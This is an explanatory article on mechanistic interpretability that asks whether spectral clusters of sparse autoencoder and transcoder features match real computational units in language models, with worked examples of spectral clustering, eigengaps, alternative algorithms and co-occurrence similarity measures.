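# Do spectral clusters of sparse autoencoder and transcoder features correspond to computational units in language models?

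## What is a feature cluster, and what would make it a computational unit?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how such a network makes its predictions by describing its internal parts and how they interact. Researchers commonly use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or its relative, the transcoder, to break the network's internal activity into thousands or millions of pieces called features. There are too many features to study one by one, so researchers often group similar ones. One way to do this is spectral clustering, an algorithm that works on a graph of pairwise similarities. The groups can look meaningful, with features about computer code in one and features about medicine in another, but it is harder to determine whether the network computes with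 anything that matches them.

### Neurons, features and dictionaries

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token separately. An MLP consists of neurons, many of which are hard to study individually because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to a mixture of unrelated things. For example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small one-layer transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

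Superposition is the usual explanation for why a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept gets its own combination of neurons, and the overlaps seldom interfere because any one text involves only a few concepts. But superposition may not be the full explanation. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for one context only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two contexts, even though nothing is in superposition.

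An SAE is a second, smaller-purpose network that tries to undo the mixing. Let x be the model's activation at some point, a long list of numbers. The SAE approximates it as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

Here b is a constant vector, fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, which is zero or positive, and dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation, which leaves most features at zero on any given token. The full set of features is called the dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's production model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions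 explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Clustering can only group features that are in the dictionary, so it misses whatever the dictionary fails to capture.

A transcoder has almost the same form as an SAE but a different target. Both compute feature activations z = f(W_enc h + b_enc) from an activation h, then output W_dec z + b_dec (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*). An SAE's output should match h, while a transcoder takes the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. An SAE feature therefore indicates that something is present in the model's state. A transcoder feature pairs a pattern in the input with the vector that the MLP adds in response, which makes transcoders the better starting point for questions about computation.

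In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, and the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of a varied set of prompts. They stress that even perfect agreement would not show that the two networks reach the answer by the same steps.

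Ameisen and colleagues use these features to draw attribution graphs. The nodes of such a graph are the features active on one prompt, the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs, and error terms for what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The weight of an edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the strength of the linear path between them, with the model's attention patterns held fixed. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features activate on "Digital", each for different spellings and contexts of the word. Only the word's first letter matters here, and all three features increase the activation of the same later features, so they merge the three into a supernode, a group of nodes that they treat as one step. They build supernodes by hand and call the process somewhat subjective; later work has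 tried to automate it.

### Why group features at all?

The first reason to cluster features is that there are so many of them. Even after pruning, the attribution graph for a single prompt often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The other reason is that one concept tends to end up in several features. A "San Francisco" feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary becomes two features in the middle-sized one and eleven in the largest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", looked for a feature that fired on all twelve, and found none. They conclude that a feature is often one of several "partial contributors" that together make up one component of the model's mechanism. If they are right, the component is a group of features, and finding the right groups is part of finding the mechanism. Their conclusion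 also fits with evidence that a dictionary's features are not a unique set of basic units of the model.

Features of one concept also may not fire together. In the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, the main Arabic-script feature does not fire on the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature fires instead. Clustering features by whether they fire on the same token could therefore separate two features that perform parts of the same function.

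A feature cluster is a set of features that an algorithm has grouped by their pairwise similarities. Clustering inputs or activations instead groups the texts or tokens on which the model was in a similar state. Those groups show which inputs the model processes similarly, but they don't identify parts of the model. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, for example, studies features. It takes 16,384 transcoder features per MLP layer in two small Gemma 3 models from Google, links features that fire together over 1 million tokens of text, and reports modular communities in the resulting networks.

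### What a group would have to show

There is a precedent for testing whether a single feature reflects the network's computation. Bricken and colleagues worried that an SAE, which sees only activations, could learn structure in the training data that has no bearing on what the network does, so they tested five claims about a feature for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The feature usually fires when Arabic is present, and its activation correlates at 0.74 with a separate score for Arabic text. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens, and no single neuron was equivalent to it. A dictionary trained on a second transformer with a different random seed contained a very similar feature, with a correlation of 0.91.

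A group of features can face similar demands, which run roughly from weak to strong:

1. Its members are similar on some measure.
2. People can give it a label that fits.
3. Ablating it, which means setting its members' activations to zero or another baseline, changes the model's output.
4. The change is specific, and the researcher predicted it.
5. The members act together in a way that a random group of comparable features does not.
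6. The group returns on other prompts, in other text corpora and in other dictionaries.

A group that meets all six has a good claim to be a computational unit, because its members share a specific, recurring causal role that does not come from an arbitrary grouping.

Similarity alone is very weak evidence that a cluster is a computational unit, because the algorithm selected the cluster's features for being similar. It can also mislead. *ADAG* (2026), which describes an automatic method for building supernodes, reports that features with similar inputs often push the output in opposite directions. Features can also contribute to the same computation without resembling each other. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the five features with the largest ablation effects concerned Bryant, California, capitals, Los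 Angeles and the Lakers. These features form a chain of reasoning, but clustering by meaning might well put them in different clusters.

Labels are nearly as easy to produce, now that language models write them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses GPT-5 mini to sort features into groups and name each group in under five words, with an "ungrouped" bin for weak or noisy features. The bin is a sensible safeguard, but a readable name can still be wrong about function. Ameisen and colleagues made many such mistakes with arithmetic features, where they could check every label against all the two-digit sums. When they looked only at text examples, they thought a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" was a feature for sums ending in 5.

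Ablation can rule out some active features, since, as Hanna and colleagues point out, not all of them matter to the output. But it doesn't show what role the remaining features play. In preliminary experiments for *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating features that fire on a large share of tokens made the output incoherent, which shows that those features matter but not what they do.

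Predicting the specific effect of an intervention is a harder test, as an experiment by Ameisen and colleagues shows. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one for the last digit and others for the rough size. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path, left the size paths mostly intact, and changed the answer from 95 to 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but it gave 91. The results supported the prediction that suppression would disrupt the last-digit path and not the size paths, but the prediction about the exact digit held in only one of the two cases.

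Testing whether features act jointly requires a comparison group, and few studies have a standard one. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares its labelled supernodes with matched random controls, citing the lack of a canonical baseline for clustering features in the literature. Recurrence is also hard to establish because, as Ameisen and colleagues note, different members of a category may be active on different prompts, so a group seen on one prompt may be only part of a larger group. The features themselves may also change with the dictionary. According to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

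The order is rough. Features for a topic in the text corpus could cluster together in every dictionary and still have no causal effect as a group, so recurrence without a causal effect is weak evidence of a computational unit. A real unit might also include features that seem unrelated. Ameisen and colleagues included in their "Michael Jordan" supernode a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on the basketball player, because it shared the relevant role on that prompt.

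### Five features about Texas

An invented example shows how a group of features can pass the weaker tests. Suppose a corpus contains a lot of local news from Texas, and we cluster features by co-occurrence, meaning how often they fire in the same documents. One cluster has five features. One fires on the word "Texas", one on city names, one on court citations, one on ranching and one on football teams. They co-occur far more than average, so they are similar by this measure. The strongest examples for all five are Texan, so people would probably label the group "Texas". Ablating the group on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" lowers the probability of "Austin" from 60% to 20%.

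The cluster is not a Texas unit, even though its features are similar, it is easy to label, and ablating it changes the model's output. If it were a Texas unit, ablating it should not affect answers about other states, but on the same question about Miami the probability of "Tallahassee" drops just as far. The effect comes from the city feature, which fires on American cities in general and had mostly Texan top examples only because the corpus was Texan. The other four features are inactive on both prompts, and ablating them changes nothing. Ablating the city feature with four random features reproduces the whole effect. The grouping also depends on the corpus and the dictionary. In a corpus of novels, the ranching feature clusters with features for horses and weather, and the court citation feature clusters with other legal text. A second dictionary has no such group of five at all.

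Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review of attribution-graph research by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, describe what Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, actually does on that prompt. "Texas" features become active first, then "Say Austin" features, while other paths run directly from Dallas to Austin. A group of those Texas features would pass the stronger tests if ablating it weakened "Austin" without changing answers about Florida, and if replacing it with a California group pushed the answer towards Sacramento. However, because of the direct paths, the model might still answer "Austin" after the ablation even if the Texas group is a real intermediate step.

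### A useful summary without a matching part

A more modest but reasonable reading is that feature clusters help researchers find related features but are not units the model computes with. Bricken and colleagues raise a similar doubt about single features, asking whether models are in some fundamental sense made of them or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They take no side, although finding very similar features in different models inclines them to think that features have some existence beyond one network. The doubt is stronger for clusters, which depend on a similarity measure and a clustering method as well as the dictionary.

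Summaries of this kind make it easier to browse 34 million features or find the ones worth testing, and for those purposes it matters little whether the model has a part that matches each cluster. The match becomes very important when someone wants to remove one ability by ablating one cluster and leave the rest alone. Some papers explicitly limit what they claim. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, for example, disclaims full identification of the model's internal variables, the highest of three levels of causal claim.

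The modest reading has some support because a dictionary can misrepresent the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers have evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, yet attribution graphs of addition show lookup tables with separate features for different combinations of inputs. A cluster of lookup features could reproduce the model's answers but misdescribe how the model computes them.

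Supernodes are something between a summary and a computational unit. The three "Digital" features belong together on the acronym prompt because the word starts with D. On a prompt about watches or cameras, the first letter would hardly matter, and the same three features might belong with different features or do separate jobs. Standard clustering assigns each feature to one fixed group. If the groups of features that work together change from prompt to prompt, no single partition of the dictionary can match them all.

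## How does spectral clustering form groups?

Spectral clustering puts each feature into exactly one of k groups, where the researcher chooses k. Mathematicians first proposed dividing graphs using eigenvectors in 1973, and *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) credits a few papers from around 2000 with making the method popular in machine learning. *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation* (Shi and Malik) used it to divide photographs into regions, treating each pixel as a node of a graph. *On Spectral Clustering* (Ng, Jordan and Weiss) gave a short recipe for grouping points by their distances. The method takes a table of similarities as input, so it works for features as well as pixels, and it uses no information about the language model beyond what is in the table.

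### The steps

1. Build the affinity matrix A, whose entry Aᵢⱼ is the similarity of features i and j. The matrix must be symmetric with no negative entries, and Ng and colleagues set its diagonal to zero.
2. Add up each row of A. The sum dᵢ is the degree of feature i, meaning its total similarity to all the others. The degree matrix D has these sums on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
3. Compute the normalised Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix. With a zero diagonal in A, this puts 1 on the diagonal of L and −Aᵢⱼ/√(dᵢdⱼ) everywhere else.
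4. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues and set them side by side as columns. Row i of the resulting table has k numbers, which serve as new coordinates for feature i.
5. Group the rows with k-means. This simpler algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

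Most of the work happens in step 4. An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one per feature, that multiplication by L only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For an eigenvector f of length 1, the eigenvalue equals

½ Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ (fᵢ/√dᵢ − fⱼ/√dⱼ)²

Each term in the sum penalizes giving different numbers to two similar features. A small eigenvalue therefore means that its eigenvector gives similar features similar numbers, after adjusting for degree. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and in a connected graph its eigenvector carries no information about groups. If the graph has several pieces with no links between them, it has one zero eigenvalue for each piece, and the eigenvectors for these eigenvalues together identify the pieces.

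The published versions differ in whether they rescale each row to length 1 before running k-means. Ng and colleagues do, which can go wrong for a feature with a very low degree, meaning one that resembles almost nothing else in the dictionary. Its coordinates may be tiny, and stretching them to length 1 magnifies any noise in them. For this reason von Luxburg prefers the variant I − D⁻¹A, which is equivalent to the one Shi and Malik use and needs no rescaling.

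For a large dictionary, the researcher must also choose which links to keep in the graph. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and computing eigenvectors takes much less computation if most entries of A are zero. As a first choice, von Luxburg recommends linking each feature only to its nearest neighbours. However, if this breaks the graph into more disconnected pieces than the k groups requested, the algorithm returns pieces of the graph as clusters, so the clusters depend on which links the researcher dropped.

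### Two groups of three

Take six features in two groups of three. Two features in the same group have a similarity of 0.8, and two features in different groups have a similarity of 0.1. Every feature has a degree of 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.9. The entries of L are therefore 1 on the diagonal, −0.8/1.9 ≈ −0.421 for a pair in the same group, and −0.1/1.9 ≈ −0.053 for a pair in different groups. Its eigenvalues are

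0, 0.316, 1.421, 1.421, 1.421, 1.421

The eigenvector for eigenvalue 0 gives all six features the same number. The eigenvector for 0.316 gives +1 to one group and −1 to the other, up to scale. As a check, the first row of L times this vector is 1 − 2 × 0.421 + 3 × 0.053 ≈ 0.316. With k = 2, three features have the coordinates (1, 1) and the other three have (1, −1), so k-means easily separates the two groups.

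The method found the groups here despite the weak links between them. Without those links, the eigenvalues would be 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, and the first two eigenvectors would separate the groups perfectly. The Davis-Kahan theorem limits how far such links can move the eigenvectors. The limit is the size of the change to L divided by the gap between the eigenvalues in use and the rest. This theorem is the main reason to expect the method to work when real groups exist. If the weak links get stronger or the gap gets smaller, the limit soon becomes too loose to be useful.

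### The cut that the eigenvectors approximate

The algorithm can also be understood as an approximate solution to a graph-cutting problem. If we divide the features into two groups, S and T, the cut is the total similarity of all pairs with one member in each group. Shi and Malik point out that choosing the division with the smallest cut favours splitting off small sets of isolated nodes, because a small set has few links to cut.

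Suppose we add a seventh feature to the example, with a similarity of 0.1 to each of the other six. Splitting off this feature cuts a total similarity of 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. Separating the two groups of three cuts 1.2, whichever group the seventh feature joins. The smallest cut therefore isolates the seventh feature and leaves the two real groups together.

Shi and Malik's remedy is to compare the cut with the size of each group:

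Ncut(S, T) = cut(S, T)/vol(S) + cut(S, T)/vol(T)

Here vol(S), the volume of S, is the sum of its members' degrees. Cutting off the seventh feature, which has a degree of 0.6, severs all of its links, so the first fraction is 1 and the normalised cut is 1.05. Separating the two groups gives 1.2/6.0 + 1.2/6.6 ≈ 0.38, which is much better. A very small group nearly always has a high ratio of cut links to volume, so normalising discourages very unequal partitions.

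The normalised cut can also be described using a random walk that jumps from feature to feature with probability proportional to similarity. It is the chance of leaving S in one step when in S, plus the chance of leaving T in one step when in T. In the original example with six features, the chance of leaving either group is 0.3/1.9 ≈ 0.158, so the normalised cut is 0.316. Finding the best normalised cut is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. The eigenvectors solve an easier version, in which a feature's label can be any number instead of one of two fixed values. The second eigenvalue is the lowest possible normalised cut in this easier version, so no partition into two groups can have a lower one. In the example, the second eigenvalue is also 0.316, so the partition happens to reach this limit.

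The solution to the easier problem may differ greatly from the solution to the real one. The tutorial describes a ladder-shaped graph with some rungs missing, on which the best cut goes across the ladder and severs two links. Unnormalised spectral clustering, which uses D − A in place of L, always cuts lengthwise through the rungs, so it severs more links as the ladder gets longer. *Community detection in graphs* (2009), a review of the field, also says it is unclear how close the method comes to the true minimum. So even a researcher who wants the best normalised cut can't assume that spectral clustering has found it.

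The choice of Laplacian hardly matters when all features have similar degrees, as in the example with six features, but the case for normalising is strong when degrees vary a lot. *Consistency of spectral clustering* (2008) recommends normalising whenever possible, because the unnormalised version can produce clusters that contain a single point as the sample grows, while the normalised version converges under mild conditions.

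*ADAG* compares spectral clustering with the normalised and unnormalised Laplacian on MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These are not SAE or transcoder features, but the effect of normalising comes from the algorithm and should carry over. Normalising made cluster sizes more even. With 16 clusters, the standard deviation of the cluster sizes was 0.34 times their mean with the normalised Laplacian and 1.91 times with the unnormalised one. With 64 clusters, the figures were 0.39 and 3.05. Normalising also reduced the share of same-cluster pairs with entirely opposite effects on the output, from 11.7% to 0.0% at 64 clusters.

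Normalising made the clusters more even in size but no tighter. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer items lie to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. At 64 clusters, it was 0.19 with normalising and 0.20 without. The evenness comes from the objective, and there is no particular reason to expect a language model's parts to be similar in size. If one role involved three features and another three hundred, a method that favours clusters of similar size might well split the larger set or attach other features to the smaller one.

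### How many groups?

Researchers have to choose k before they run the algorithm. They usually use the eigengap rule, which is to list the eigenvalues in increasing order and choose k so that the first k are small and the next one is much larger. The rule is based on the ideal case, where k separate pieces give k zero eigenvalues followed by a jump. For the two groups of three, the gap after the first eigenvalue is 0.316, the gap after the second is 1.105, and the remaining gaps are 0, so the rule correctly gives k = 2.

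Now put six features in a ring. Each is equally similar to its two neighbours and has no similarity to the other three. Features for the days of the week might look a little like this, since Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. The eigenvalues of L are 1 − cos(2πj/6) for j = 0 to 5, or in increasing order

0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2

The largest gap, 1.0, comes after the third eigenvalue, so choosing k by the largest gap gives k = 3. But the ring has no natural boundaries, because every feature is in the same position as every other. A line drawn between two neighbours could just as well be drawn between the next two.

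With k = 3, the first column of coordinates is constant, and the other two place the six features at the corners of a regular hexagon. K-means does best by pairing neighbours, either 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and 5 with 6, or 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and 6 with 1. These two groupings are equally good, so the starting positions of the centres determine which one it returns. With k = 2, the best normalised cut is 0.667, and three ways of halving the ring achieve it. For the two groups of three, by contrast, the correct partition scores 0.316 and the next-best partition scores 0.868.

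The gaps alone barely distinguish real groups (1.105) from no groups (1.0), partly because the ring is small. In a ring of 60 features, no gap exceeds about 0.10, and most researchers would notice that none stands out. But a program that picked the largest gap would still choose about 30 groups.

Shi and Malik noticed this problem. Some eigenvectors vary smoothly across an image instead of jumping between two values, and many different splitting points then have similar normalised cuts. They called the resulting partitions "highly uncertain and unstable" and added a check that excludes such eigenvectors based on how evenly their values are spread. Ng and colleagues' method has no such check.

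The algorithm returns k groups whether or not k groups exist. With k = 3, it would return three groups even for the two groups of three. The third eigenvalue, 1.421, occurs four times, so infinitely many third eigenvectors are equally valid, and the extra division would depend on which one the software computed. Getting k clusters is therefore not evidence that the features form k clusters, or any clusters at all.

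Even where clusters exist, the eigengap rule works best when they are well separated. The tutorial tests it on three samples from a mixture of four bell curves, with wider curves in each successive sample. The gap after the fourth eigenvalue is clear when the curves are well apart, less obvious when they start to overlap, and absent when they overlap heavily. Dictionary features are probably closer to the overlapping cases, if only because one feature can relate to several topics.

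More than one value of k may also be reasonable. Ng and colleagues consider a cluster that itself consists of two well-separated parts, and remark that no algorithm could be expected to guess whether someone wants the parts or the whole. For example, features for French cities might form a group within a larger group for places, and neither grouping would be wrong. Shi and Malik preferred to return a tree of divisions for this reason. *ADAG* sets k by hand, which is sensible when the goal is a readable graph but leaves the researcher to decide the number of clusters.

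### Other ways to form groups

Much of the research on feature clusters uses other algorithms, which make different assumptions about what a group is. In *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, McInnes and Healy (2017) distinguish partitioning, which puts every item in a group, from clustering in a stricter sense, which finds natural groups and may leave items out. Spectral clustering is a form of partitioning by this definition. They note that when there are no clear clusters, partitioning "will simply return a poor solution".

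Leiden is an algorithm for finding communities, or densely linked groups, in a network. It often maximises modularity, the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected by chance, given each node's degree. A resolution parameter takes the place of k, and higher values give more groups. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, designed it to replace the popular Louvain algorithm, which in their experiments produced communities of which up to 16% were disconnected. Leiden guarantees connected communities, but it can still split a network that has no real groups. On the ring, treating everything as one group gives a modularity of 0, while two groups of three or three pairs both give 0.167, so maximising modularity at the standard resolution of 1 would break up the ring too. Maximising modularity can also merge small communities into larger ones. The paper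 describes an alternative objective that avoids this by requiring each community to have at least a chosen density of links.

Connected components are a simpler way to form groups. The researcher picks a threshold, links every pair of features above it, and treats each connected piece as a group. This assumes that one threshold separates the groups everywhere, and a single stray link can merge two of them. Ng and colleagues tried it on three touching circles of points, adjusting the threshold to get three groups, and one of the groups was a single point. However, the method does keep the ring together as one group at any threshold below the strength of its links.

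HDBSCAN finds regions where points are densely packed. In effect, it considers every distance threshold, discards groups below a minimum size, and keeps those that persist over a wide range of thresholds. It doesn't require choosing k in advance, can find groups of different densities, and labels the remaining points as noise.

| Method | What the researcher sets | Ring of six | Stray seventh feature |
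|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral clustering | number of groups | always k groups | joins a group of three (k = 2) |
| Leiden with modularity | resolution | two or three groups (resolution 1) | joins a group of three (resolution 1) |
| Connected components | similarity threshold | one group | stays on its own (threshold between 0.1 and 0.8) |
| HDBSCAN | minimum group size | no split | noise (minimum size 3) |

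The stray feature is equally similar to both groups of three, so spectral clustering with k = 2 assigns it to one of them arbitrarily. A dictionary may contain many features like this, and a partition spreads them among the clusters, where they can make a cluster's label less clear or add unrelated effects when someone ablates it. HDBSCAN avoids this by labeling such features as noise. McInnes and Healy, who developed a faster version of HDBSCAN, recommend density-based methods for exploring data, but for other purposes HDBSCAN may leave out too much. Features that are only loosely similar may still work together in the model, and HDBSCAN could label all of them as noise.

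## How much do the groups depend on the similarity measure?

All of these algorithms take a table of similarities as input, and researchers have several ways to fill it in. If one feature in a dictionary fires on "Monday" and another fires on "Tuesday", whether the two are similar depends on what we compare.

One way to measure the similarity of two features is the cosine of their decoder directions, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It measures whether the features add similar vectors to the reconstruction. Features for two weekdays would probably score high, because weekdays play similar roles in most sentences. The cosine is computed without any text, so it can't show whether two features are ever active in the same situations.

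Co-occurrence measures whether features fire in the same text. The weekday features almost never fire on the same token, but they may often fire on the same page. Activation correlation also takes into account how strongly the features fire, so two features score high if their activations rise and fall together.

Attribution similarity compares features by their estimated causes and effects, such as their edges in an attribution graph. It comes closest to measuring what the model computes, but two features can be similar on one prompt and different on another. For example, when the task is to name the next day, the Monday feature should support "Tuesday" and the Tuesday feature should support "Wednesday". When the task is to say whether the shop is open on weekdays, both should support "yes".

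### Five ways to count co-occurrence

Researchers who agree to use co-occurrence must still choose a formula to turn the counts into a score. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tried five formulas in *The Geometry of Concepts*. For features A and B, let m₁₁ be the number of text blocks in which both fire, m₁₀ the number in which only A fires, m₀₁ the number in which only B fires, and m₀₀ the number in which neither fires. A fires in n_A blocks, B fires in n_B, and there are N blocks in total.

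- Jaccard = m₁₁/(m₁₁ + m₁₀ + m₀₁), the share of blocks with either feature that have both
- Dice = 2m₁₁/(n_A + n_B), the shared blocks relative to the average of the two totals
- Overlap = m₁₁/min(n_A, n_B), the share of the rarer feature's blocks that also have the other
- Simple matching = (m₁₁ + m₀₀)/N, the share of all blocks in which the features are both on or both off
- Phi = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁)/√(n_A(N − n_A)n_B(N − n_B)), the ordinary correlation coefficient for two on-off variables

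Suppose feature A fires in 1,000 of 10,000 blocks, and feature B fires in 10 of those 1,000 and nowhere else. A might be a feature for legal text and B for one rare legal phrase. The table compares this pair with two others.

| Measure | A in 1,000 blocks, B in 10, 10 shared | Two features in 10 blocks each, none shared | Two features in 1,000 blocks each, 500 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.01 | 0 | 0.333 |
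| Dice | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Overlap | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Simple matching | 0.901 | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Phi | 0.095 | −0.001 | 0.444 |

For A and B, overlap is 1 because B never fires without A, while Jaccard and Dice are close to 0 because A usually fires without B. Phi is only 0.095, but that is the highest value possible for two features with these frequencies. Clustering by phi or Jaccard therefore tends to separate a rare feature from a common one even when the rare one never fires without it. Overlap has the opposite problem, because a feature that fires in only one block scores 1 with every other feature that fires in that block.

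Simple matching gives its highest score to the two rare features that never fire together, because both are inactive in 9,980 blocks. Most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive most of the time, so a high score mostly reflects rarity, and a cluster built from these scores may contain features that have nothing in common except that they rarely fire.

Jaccard and Dice always rank pairs in the same order, because Dice equals 2J/(1 + J), which increases with J, the Jaccard score. The top 1% of pairs is therefore the same under both measures, and agreement between them is not independent support for a cluster.

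### Choices made before clustering

The length of the text block can matter as much as the formula. If two features fire independently, each on one token in 1,000, their expected Jaccard score is about 0.0005 when co-occurrence is counted by token. When it is counted by blocks of 256 tokens, each feature fires in about 23% of blocks, and the score rises to about 0.13. Phi stays near 0 in both cases because it subtracts the overlap expected by chance.

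In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) measured the effect of block length using real features. They ran a biology textbook through a model, linked features by Jaccard score, and calculated how much of the total link weight joined features from the same chapter. The share was 87% when they counted co-occurrence by sentence, 81% by paragraph, 58% by subchapter and 23% by chapter. A feature counts as present in a chapter if it fires in any sentence there, so many unrelated features look alike when co-occurrence is counted by chapter.

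A sensible block length depends on whether the researcher is looking for topics or for features that fire on the same token. Li and colleagues chose 256 tokens because they wanted features that fire in the same document. Single-token blocks would have missed the link between Monday and Tuesday.

The researcher also has to decide when a feature counts as firing. Li and colleagues counted any feature as firing when its activation was above 1. Features can have very different typical strengths, so a fixed threshold may exclude most of one feature's activity and almost none of another's. Winnicki and colleagues set each feature's threshold from the distribution of its activations. The threshold can also change what a feature seems to be about. For example, the Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues studied was less specific to Arabic when it fired weakly, so with a low threshold some of its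 co-occurrences would come from other text.

Most researchers then discard weak links. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did this with an SAE of about 65,000 features on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each pair of features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether one feature fired helps predict whether the other did, and normalised the score by how unpredictable each feature is on its own. They kept the top 1% of pairs, roughly 21 million links, or about 650 per feature. They then divided the graph into communities with the Leiden algorithm, rather than spectral clustering, and dropped those with fewer than four features, which left 814 clusters.

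The number 814 depends on these settings as well as on the features, and a different cut-off or minimum size would probably change it. A single cut-off for the whole dictionary also tends to leave features with only weak similarities without any links. Winnicki and colleagues instead kept each feature's strongest neighbours, so even an isolated feature has some links, however weak. Such a feature could end up unassigned under the cut-off but inside a cluster under the neighbour rule.

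Negative similarities also have to be converted, because cosine, phi and activation correlation can all fall below zero but a standard affinity matrix can't have negative entries. Suppose three pairs of features have similarities of 0.8, 0 and −0.8. Setting negative values to zero gives 0.8, 0 and 0, which treats opposite features as unrelated. Taking absolute values gives 0.8, 0 and 0.8, which treats opposite features as alike. Rescaling all similarities to run from 0 to 1 gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which keeps the order but links every unrelated pair. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, those links would give each feature a total similarity of about 8,000 to unrelated features, far more than its total similarity to a few dozen real neighbours. Li and colleagues used the plain dot product of decoder directions as their affinity and don't explain in the paper what they did with negative values.

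Setting negative similarities to zero would discard the evidence for some groups. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that several features may divide up one continuous concept, such as temperature, with each covering part of the range. These features are active at different times, so their activity can be anti-correlated even though they belong together. The researchers therefore use a statistical model from physics to find pairs with a strong link of either sign, and this method recovered the groups they had built into synthetic data.

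Mutual information has no sign, so it can also give a high score to features that tend not to fire together. Two features that each fire in half of all samples, but never in the same one, get the maximum normalised score of 1, the same as two features that always fire together. The effect is much weaker for rarer features. If each fires in 10% of samples and they never fire together, the score is only 0.03.

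### What happens when the measure changes

The most direct comparison is a small experiment in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026), which represents each of 2,048 SAE features from GPT-2 Small as a graph of tokens. The nodes are the 30 tokens that appear most often near the feature's stronger activations, and links join tokens that repeatedly appear close together there. Two features count as similar if their graphs have similar patterns of links and frequencies, even if the tokens differ. The experiment then clusters the features by running k-means on two leading eigenvectors of the similarity matrix, which resembles spectral clustering but doesn't use a Laplacian.

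Templates generated about 79,000 tokens of synthetic text in 13 styles, including Python code, web addresses, formal emails and short passages in Spanish and Japanese. The range of styles guarantees variety, but templates repeat wording far more than ordinary text does, which might make the patterns of links look cleaner than they are.

The main result is an "alphabetic purity" of 0.516 for the token graphs and 0.000 for decoder cosine. This gap means less than its size suggests, because purity here is a very simple measure. Each token is labelled symbolic, alphabetic, numeric or mixed according to its characters, and each feature takes the most common label among its tokens. A cluster's purity is the share of its features that have the cluster's most common label. Alphabetic purity is the average over clusters where that label is alphabetic. With token graphs, only one of the ten clusters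 qualified, and about 83 of its 161 features were alphabetic. With decoder cosine, no cluster qualified, so the score was zero.

Over all ten clusters, purity was 0.760 for token graphs and 0.754 for decoder cosine. These scores make both measures look better than they are, because purity can't fall below the share of the most common label, which is what a single cluster of all the features would score. The decoder clusters seem to score exactly this minimum, and the token graphs barely exceed it. Counting each feature's top tokens did better than both, with 0.854 overall and 0.749 for alphabetic purity. So the experiment shows that decoder directions miss a distinction visible in the surrounding text, but it doesn't show that a graph is needed to find it.

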